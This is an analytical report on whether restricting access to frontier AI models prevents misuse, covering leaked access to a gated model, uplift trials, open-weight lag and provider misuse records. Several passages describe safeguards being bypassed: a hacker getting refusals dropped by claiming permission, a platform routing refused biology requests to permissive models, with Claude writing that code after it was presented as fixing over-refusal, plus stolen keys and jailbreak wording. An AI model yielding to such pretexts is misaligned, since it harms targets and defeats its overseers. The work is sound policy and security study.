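The head start also depends on keeping attackers away from the model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private online chat group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They still had access when Bloomberg published its report about two weeks later, and had reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

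Nobody appears to have been harmed, and the group seems to have been more curious than malicious. But the public learned of this case through a journalist, and a criminal or a foreign intelligence service would have had every reason to keep its access secret. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought China must already have the model too, but he offered no evidence. His more general point, that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, is easier to defend. If 5,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is over 99%.

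The present limits of 75 and 25 users in Anthropic's upper tiers and the rules on logins and devices reduce this risk for each organisation, but admitting more organisations increases the overall risk. Criminals may also steal or buy the accounts of people who passed the checks.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how often vetted users misuse their access. Both describe their monitoring, but not how many members they have warned or expelled, or how many flagged requests turned out to be harmful. These numbers would help outsiders judge whether a photo ID and a two-day review are enough for the lowest tier. They would not include misuse that the monitoring failed to catch, however, and a low rate could mean that most applicants were honest to begin with. Measuring the effect of the vetting itself would also require knowing what rejected applicants went on to do.

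### Defenders who are left out

Attackers can switch from a well-defended company to a weaker one, so repairs at the approved firms may shift some attacks to other organisations. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos after the June expansion, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Repairs to shared software protect many of them indirectly. For example, a hospital that updates Windows gets Microsoft's fixes, though these don't protect software that only the hospital uses.

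Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A developer that admits one security company and not its rival can influence which of them succeeds. Developers can also gain from selling scarce access to their best models, although Anthropic gave its first partners generous credits.

Outsiders had trouble with the public models too. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's safeguards would block some legitimate security work, and Axios reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates from the leading models. According to an October version of its programme page, Anthropic may reject an organisation if it can't verify who the applicant is or worries that a government could force the applicant to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about companies that mainly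 serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible, but acting on them excludes some defenders who have dangerous enemies.

There is little evidence on whether firms left out of Glasswing were attacked more as a result. Mosk found that attacks on Chinese products usually come to light much later than attacks on the Glasswing firms. Only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws in his main sample were known to have been used in attacks within three months of publication, too few to detect whether attacks shifted to the firms left out. Chinese firms did not publish fewer flaws in their own products after the launch, so the gap opened because the Glasswing firms sped up.

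*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on a blog by AI forecasters, makes a broader case against holding models back. It accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. But it argues that, over a period of years, early public release lets more people learn what the models can do and prepare for them, and that a release limited to selected partners misses most of that benefit. It also raises the concern that delay concentrates power in the companies that have the models, and it tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. The post acknowledges that public release has a large downside, because it also helps competitors build more powerful AI faster.

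### Access to the model and exclusion of others

Mosk measured what firms achieved with Mythos, not the effect of restricting it. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone on 7 April, the same firms would have had it too, and they might have found just as many flaws. Any benefit of the restriction itself comes from what it stopped attackers from doing in the meantime, which no study has measured.

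A better test will come when anyone can use an equally capable model without safeguards. If the head start worked, attacks should rise less on software that Glasswing members had searched and repaired than on similar software they had not. If attacks rise equally on both, either the members repaired too little or their customers did not install the repairs.

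## What gated models add to what is freely available

A developer that keeps attackers away from a model can prevent only the harm they could not have done without it. They still have web searches, textbooks and open-weight models, and the open-weight models keep improving. To measure what AI models add to these alternatives in biology, researchers have compared what some novices achieved with AI models to what others achieved with only the internet. In hacking, they have compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private.

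### The most a restriction can prevent

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain crime. Without AI, 3% of them would succeed. With the best open-weight model 5% would succeed, and with a new, more capable model 9% would. If the developer let everyone use the new model, there would be 90 successful crimes a year. If a gate kept out every criminal, they would use the open-weight model instead and succeed 50 times, so the gate would prevent 40 crimes. If a quarter of the criminals got past the gate, it would prevent 30.

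In symbols, the most a restriction can prevent is

N × (p₁ − p₀)

where N is the number of people who try, p₁ their success rate with the restricted model and p₀ their success rate with the best alternative. This is the model's marginal risk. It already allows for displacement, because p₀ describes people who have switched. If another company then publishes a model that raises p₀ to 8%, the ceiling drops from 40 crimes to 10, even though the gate works as well as it did before.

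In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this idea central to the debate about open models with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They proposed a framework for assessing how serious a threat already was, which defences exist, and what a model adds to older technology. They concluded that there was too little research at the time to determine how much open models added.

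The formula holds N fixed, but a model that makes a crime look easy could tempt more people to try it. If 1,500 people tried instead of 1,000, there would be 135 crimes with the new model, and a perfect gate would prevent 85 of them. A trial that recruits its participants can estimate success rates, but not how many more people the model would tempt.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with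 AI tools blocked. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, so the trial came close to testing what an ungated model adds.

The participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of making a virus. Staff told them what to achieve but not how. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

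Nine successes are far too few to show that the models made no difference. The confidence interval runs from a 76% fall in the completion rate to a 2.6-fold rise. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Almost everyone had expected more people to finish. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 47 biosecurity and virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Hong and colleagues report that the survey's forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

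AI seemed to help people get further. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, more people with AI reached the step. When the team pooled all five tasks, it estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned analysis. Still, it makes a very large average effect from mid-2025 models unlikely.

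### The same question at a computer

Novices gained much more from AI on written and coding tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI could use several leading models and compare the models' answers. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

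The paper calls this "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts limited to the internet.

| Study | Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
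|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, 153 novices | Completed the core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Same study | Succeeded in growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 57 novices | Accuracy across all test sets | About 5% | Over 17% |
| Same study | Score on the virology test | 5.1% | 27.7% |

The design was looser than the laboratory trial's. Ten people with no science background answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one task each, either with or without AI. On one test set, people with AI scored slightly lower than those without it. The team had given everyone the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the benefit of AI, and some models refused to help.

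Elsewhere, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Their requests were exam questions, and more obviously malicious requests might have been refused more often. But a developer that controls access mainly through refusals may prevent much less than the ceiling allows.

### Why the answers differ

Participants in a computer-based test can submit the model's answers as their own. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so copying more would often have raised the novices' scores. Copying answers was not enough in the laboratory trial, where participants had to handle equipment and judge by eye whether cells were healthy. Both groups in that trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

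Novices also can't easily tell when a model is wrong. The models in the laboratory trial often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner, but they ordered the right things about as often as those without it. An expert might have caught the mistakes. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But experts wrote those questions, and a novice may not know what to ask.

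Long projects also have bottlenecks. Suppose a project has five steps, and 95% of novices fail one of them with or without AI. Even if a model makes the other four trivial, no more than 5% of novices will finish. A written test that scores each question separately would show a large improvement, while a trial that counts finished projects would show little or none.

Earlier studies had mostly tested written planning. The 2026 comparison of human trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* includes a 2024 exercise with 15 teams and an Anthropic trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts. Neither found a significant benefit. In Anthropic's later trial of Claude Opus 4, participants with the model did 2.53 times as well as those without it. The difference may reflect better models, but the samples were small and the tasks differed.

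Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more, because they can ask precise questions and check the answers. Both 2026 papers also tested systems from mid-2025, and current ones are far more capable. The laboratory result is therefore decent evidence that gating those models would have prevented little harm from untrained people working alone, but much weaker evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a model from December 2026.

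The internet alone is also no longer the right comparison, since anyone can download a capable model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more relevant comparison, a small trial that the company Reflection ran before releasing its model Beam. Novices had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, using either Beam or the open-weight Kimi K3. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The trial can't really support that conclusion, because it was small enough to miss a substantial difference between the models and had no internet-only group to show what either added.

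### Four to seven months behind

Hacking is easier to study because a model can do the whole job on a computer, without a novice having to carry out the steps. Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag. They test an open-weight model, find the first closed model that achieved a similar score, and count the months between the two releases.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first such comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It tested models on 70 short tasks, each measuring a particular skill, and on simulated networks that they had to attack from beginning to end.

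GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a 32-step exercise on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

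The July estimate came with a warning that open-weight models, though only four months behind February's models, would not necessarily match April's by August. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances that spring, and no open-weight model had yet matched them.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

Tests of the next big open-weight model, Kimi K3, showed how large the remaining gap was. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it before the weights were public. In one test, the model received 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code and had to turn them into working attacks.

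*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that the leading US models averaged 76.2%. These scores, which put Kimi K3 at almost half the US average, give credit for partial progress. Counting only attacks that let the attacker run any code they like, Kimi K3 succeeded in none of the 41 attempts, while the best models averaged 20 successes. Zero successes in 41 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

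Kimi K3 did better on the simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two strongest models did so in six and seven. An attacker who can make ten attempts needs only one to succeed. But the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and in a real network the nine failures might alert someone.

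Other testers also found that Kimi K3's main weakness was reliability. The security company Irregular ran the model on its own machines for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, which no publicly evaluated model had solved at the end of 2025. It made progress on the harder tasks involving real software but didn't complete an attack in any of them.

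Moonshot narrowed the gap within about three months. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed hacking material from the training data before publishing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which undid about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3, which had scored 33%.

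In December AISI tested the new model on three simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Anthropic has since built stronger models. But Moonshot gave its model away, so anyone with enough hardware could now run something comparable to a model that only selected organisations had been allowed to use five months earlier. On this test, Moonshot caught up slightly sooner than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic had forecast for its rivals.

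### Why the estimates of the lag vary

Estimates of the lag depend on what researchers test. Raschka (2026) measured general capability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and found on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model released that week, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag in general capability since January 2026 at four months. It estimates a lag of six to seven months in hacking (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), based on GLM-5.3 rather than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

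| Source | Ability tested | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | Released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, counting to the publication of its weights |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
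| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Ergo | 177 days |

Public tests probably overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train models to do well on questions they have seen. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 465* that he suspected this had happened with Kimi K3. Such training should have less effect on results from AISI's own simulated networks, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's result there is more impressive than its scores on public tests.

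The lag has shortened over the longer term. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The lag in hacking seems to have stopped shrinking during the second half of 2026, since AISI says it has "broadly held". If closed models improve faster, a steady five-month lag leaves open models further behind in ability. Meanwhile, the absolute danger from open models keeps rising.

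### What a few months are worth

Because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, restricting a closed model delays access to its abilities instead of preventing it permanently. Suppose attackers would carry out 20 extra attacks a month with a new model, and an open-weight equivalent appears after five months. Gating the model would then prevent at most 100 attacks. If nobody uses those five months to reduce the threat, the 20 extra attacks a month will still begin, five months later.

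If defenders spend those five months fixing half the weaknesses attackers would have used, there will be 10 fewer attacks a month after the open model arrives. That prevents another 120 attacks over the following year, more than the delay prevented. Some of those fixes would have happened anyway once the attacks started, so the true gain is smaller, but most of the benefit of a temporary restriction may still come after it stops working.

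Anthropic tried to use the delay this way in Project Glasswing, but its model found flaws much faster than software makers repaired them. The repairs can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixed versions reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per attack.

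A lag of a few months helps less in fields where people can't fix the weaknesses in that time. A company can patch a browser, but no similar fix protects a person whose photographs an image model can turn into a sexual deepfake. In biology, stockpiling vaccines or improving the checks on orders of genetic material could take years, and a five-month lag would cover only a small part of that.

### Do open weights make gating pointless?

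Tom Uren, who writes a security newsletter, thinks freely available models largely remove the benefit of restricting access to others. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, he calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos, and should work on better security instead of export bans and stricter safeguards.

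Clark agrees with part of the diagnosis, although his company sells gated models. Most AI policy assumes that a few companies run the powerful models, so governments can act through those companies. Open-weight models as good as Kimi K3 break that assumption.

AISI's December result has confirmed much of what Uren expected in June, but his argument works better against permanent restrictions than temporary ones. In June, no open-weight model was close to Mythos on the hardest hacking tasks. Kimi K3, released the following month, failed at all 41 full attacks on Chrome's software. If the gate kept out attackers who wanted those abilities that summer, it made a real difference to what they could do.

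Gating can also still matter because attackers differ in skill. Uren conceded that criminals could not yet ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign. He thought such models mainly sped up the work of people who already knew what they were doing. Anyone using a less reliable model has to notice when it goes wrong, so a gap in reliability matters more to an unskilled attacker than to an expert. Gating would therefore prevent more harm by amateurs than by professionals. Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement on long attacks has weakened this argument too.

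The cost of running freely available models is a weaker barrier than it looks. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as the Llama model that needed $200,000 of processors, so few people can run it at home, but renting it is far more affordable. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

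A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor its customers and cut them off, as the developer of a closed model can. People who want to use the largest open models cheaply therefore often face restrictions too, if the host chooses to enforce them. A well-funded group can avoid the host by renting processors and running the model itself, but a teenager probably can't, unless a smaller model is good enough.

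Gating might also slow the progress of open models. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported accusations that Moonshot had trained its models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, which is called distillation. It suggested that this could explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing attacks than at other tasks. If closed models refuse to write attacks, their outputs contain few examples to learn from. This is only a hypothesis, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's rapid improvement suggests that any such effect was brief.

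Another objection is that the case for restrictions rests on speculation. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should allow powerful open models unless there is confident evidence of unacceptable risk. Otherwise, it warns, everyone will depend on a few companies for models they cannot inspect or adapt. The article accepts that closed access measurably lowers several risks, but says the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence on laboratory work in August 2025, but tests in 2026 have made it out of date for hacking.

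Özcan and colleagues take a middle position. They would let developers publish a model's weights once there is credible evidence that its risks are manageable, and would restrict access to models that lack such evidence. A developer using this approach needs to measure marginal risk before release, because it can't withdraw the weights if its estimate is too low. The approach also depends on other developers doing the same, since holding back a model achieves little if another company soon publishes an equally capable one.

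### Test scores and actual attacks

All these comparisons of open and closed models measure what a model can do in a test, not how many people it is used to harm. The tests also ran the US models with their safeguards disabled, while ordinary users of closed models face those safeguards. An attacker who fails the vetting must choose between a stronger closed model that may refuse and a weaker open one that usually won't. For some purposes the open model may already be more useful, even when it scores 40 points lower in a test.

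It is much less clear which models attackers choose. Uren describes a hacker of limited skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Neither refused him for long, because he told them he had permission to test the companies' security. Uren thinks the man could have done as well with a small open-weight model on his own computer. If so, better restrictions on the closed models would have protected few of the companies. Still, his choice of the closed models suggests that he found them better or more convenient, or that he had never had a reason to look elsewhere.

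One case cannot show which explanation is right. Cases involving closed models are also easier to find, because the companies that run them keep records, whereas the developer of a downloaded model has no record of how people use it. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking this as proof of safety. It was also weak evidence about later models, because no model available then could do what Kimi K3.1 Pro can.

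Researchers can look for a change starting from the date that model's weights were published. If gating Mythos had been holding back many attacks, some of them should appear from November 2026 onward. One month is too short to tell, especially because victims often discover a break-in long after it happens. A rise in attacks would also be hard to attribute to one model, because closed models, other open models and attackers' skills are improving too.

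## Misuse recorded on services that screen their users

Companies that control access to their AI systems can watch for misuse, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published many cases in 2025 and 2026. These are the best records of what people do after a company cuts them off, although the companies chose which cases to publish.

### What a provider can see

A provider receives the text of every request, along with the account it came from, the internet address and often payment details. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a process in which software, staff, partners or public sources flag suspicious activity. Investigators then review it, try to work out who is responsible, ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve detection.

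Providers also warn one another. After a lead from Meta, OpenAI banned a Chinese network that was writing posts on both sides of American political arguments, according to OpenAI's *Operation "Uncle Spam"* (2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Anthropic about banned users returning to its service, and that Anthropic then found someone using Claude to write fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics.

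Providers see much less of what happens outside their services. Anthropic can watch someone plan a campaign, but it relies on public reporting and other companies' data to learn whether anyone read the resulting content. Some misuse has also reached Claude through business customers whose conversations Anthropic does not keep.

A provider cannot screen or ban people who run a downloaded model on their own machines. In one of Anthropic's cases, a consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped them from designing more of the system with Claude. But the system uses a model running on local machines to write dossiers on phone users, so the ban did not affect it.

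### Two influence campaigns on ChatGPT

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian influence campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed articles in English-language media. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* reports that the Russian group used VPNs to get around the company's block on Russia, and that the Iranian group also connected through VPNs.

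Russian operators ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, which hired people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

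The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to make campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI still placed the campaign in the fifth of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond where it started. OpenAI had never before given that rating to a campaign it disrupted.

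The Iranian group used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to pitch them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The earliest appeared in July 2025, more than a year before the announcement, and the latest in October 2026. The group also generated social media comments, which drew little attention.

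OpenAI learned a lot about the Russian campaign from the reports the operators wrote with ChatGPT. In one, they claimed to have sent schools in Lima a fake official email about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, but warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

The bans probably did limited damage to both campaigns. They took away a tool for editing and writing reports, but the Russians still had their front organisation and the Iranians still had their contacts at news outlets. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", so the marginal risk from ChatGPT was small. How much harm the campaigns did is also unclear, since DiResta (2026) points out in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that nobody has settled whether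 such campaigns change public opinion.

Neither Antoniuk nor Bot Mutiny reports whether the operators came back. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a different influence operation, probably Russian, that did come back. It used ChatGPT to write instructions that seemed meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI could see those instructions but not the videos.

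### A ban that lasted a few days

The clearest case of people returning after a ban involves biology. In May 2026 Anthropic's software blocked a request for help with a grant application. The scientists proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to study changes that might make it spread more easily or evade immunity. Such work can help with vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

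The request had come through an unauthorised platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and told governments and other AI companies. The platform's operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was using new subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform further, and its customers could still reach Claude.

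The operator also changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator described the job as fixing excessive refusals. The case includes both circumvention (the operator and customers came back to Claude) and displacement (the riskiest requests went to other models). Anthropic knows about the displacement only because the operator used Claude to write the routing code. If the operator had used a downloaded model instead, the ban might have looked like a success.

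The research continued, and Claude helped edit some of its results. The ban may still have reduced the help the scientists received if the other models were worse at biology, but Anthropic does not say how good those models were.

In a second case, the restriction seems to have moved a researcher to less useful models. The researcher, also in an unsupported region, spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's stronger models block that kind of work, so the researcher used only two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that they provided mostly clerical help with data and study design. If so, *m* in the net-effect formula was well below 1, because the displaced requests got help that was much less dangerous than what the stronger models could have given. But Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards and had an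 incentive to find that they worked.

The company also reports that, apart from one attempt to copy a model, none of its misuse cases between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. It credits their safeguards for the absence of hacking cases. The safeguards may be part of the reason, but Fable was public for only about two of those nine months, and most people could not use Mythos at all. Investigations also take time, so some misuse from the summer may still have been undiscovered in September.

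### Stolen keys and resold accounts

Vetting users does not help much if an attacker can use an approved customer's account. Companies usually connect their software to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at the customer's expense, and their use is recorded as the customer's.

According to Anthropic, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14. In another case, criminals who had broken into companies used a key stolen from one of them to carry out further attacks for about three weeks. Anthropic says attackers took all these keys from its customers and never broke into its own systems. Screening new customers more strictly would not have stopped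 either campaign, because the owners of the keys had done nothing wrong.

Criminals can also steal access and sell it. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a network that used stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service and resold the access. Buyers used it to make prohibited images, including sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A court had already let it seize a website central to the operation, and members then began blaming one another. Acting against a seller can cut off many buyers at once. But Microsoft did not show how many buyers stopped making such images and how many switched to another seller or an open-weight model.

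People who buy access on the black market also risk being defrauded. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that offered cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and stole their real Claude credentials to sell to other resellers. If common, such fraud may deter casual users who would otherwise pay to get around a restriction, but a well-organised group can more easily test what it has bought.

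Access to restricted models seems harder to steal than access to public ones, though it can be done. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. He stole keys to public models from one company but, according to Anthropic, never reached the unreleased one. The private chat group that did get into Mythos Preview, through a contractor, was apparently less skilled.

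People share, steal and rotate accounts, so the number of banned accounts is a poor guide to the number of people behind them. One man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts, which were later closed, to produce at least 300 invented news stories supporting a political party. Another account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Closing that account cut off all of them, though only some may have been doing anything dangerous.

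### Copying models despite regional blocks

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but Chinese AI companies have used it on a huge scale for distillation, training their own models on its answers. Anthropic says it disrupted unauthorised campaigns of this kind by seven Chinese companies between February and September 2026, and it published counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts reported |
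|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main groups |
| Moonshot AI | May–July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

Moonshot's total is larger than DeepSeek's, but the totals cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average.

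When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. As with the biology platform, the ban interrupted the customer's use, but the customer had a strong reason and enough money to return. Anthropic's regional block also failed to stop Moonshot's customers, who got around it without knowing. Over ten days, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of their requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. One of these customers, who was probably connected to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of an individual.

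Safeguards on a particular model sometimes worked better than the regional block. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to learn hacking skills from Fable. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards made its answers less useful, and Zhipu eventually gave up. It then switched to another American company's best model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Its employees chose these two models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Fable's safeguards worked as intended, but Zhipu got its training data anyway, and GLM-5.3 could later turn Firefox fixes into working attacks.

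This kind of leak matters more than a single user getting past a block, because several of these companies publish their models' weights. If copying a restricted model improves an open-weight one, every attacker can do more without the restricted model, which raises *p*₀ in the formula for marginal risk. Anthropic found that copying a strong model's general reasoning can improve a weaker model's abilities in biology and hacking, even when the copied exchanges hardly mention either subject.

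The counts do not measure how much the copying contributed to the companies' models. Moonshot and Zhipu have capable researchers and might have built models nearly as good without Claude. Anthropic competes with all these companies and benefits if people think its rivals depend on it. It says it has high confidence in its attributions, but it based them on account records that outsiders cannot inspect.

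### What offenders say about refusals and bans

*Malla*, an independent study by Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024), examined 212 malicious services built on language models and traced them to eight underlying models. Some services used open-weight models without safeguards. Others passed requests to public services such as OpenAI's, with wording designed to get past refusals. The researchers collected 182 examples of such wording. Refusals evidently caused enough trouble that people shared or sold ways around them, but not enough to make everyone switch to open-weight models.

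Researchers at the security company Sophos read several criminal forums in 2023 and published a follow-up in January 2025. Both times they found many members sceptical about AI, and in 2023 they also saw stolen ChatGPT accounts for sale. In the 4chan deepfake community, members mentioned the hosted Grok about as often as the open-weight Stable Diffusion. These findings suggest that offenders kept using gated models even though ungated ones existed. But the findings are old, and the open-weight models of late 2026 are much better substitutes.

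Forum posts also give a distorted picture of misuse. Sellers exaggerate what their tools can do, careful criminals avoid discussing their methods, and mentioning a model doesn't prove that anyone used it. As with the posts about Italy's ChatGPT block, people who gave up are mostly missing from the forums, so these studies can show that some offenders persist but not what share do.

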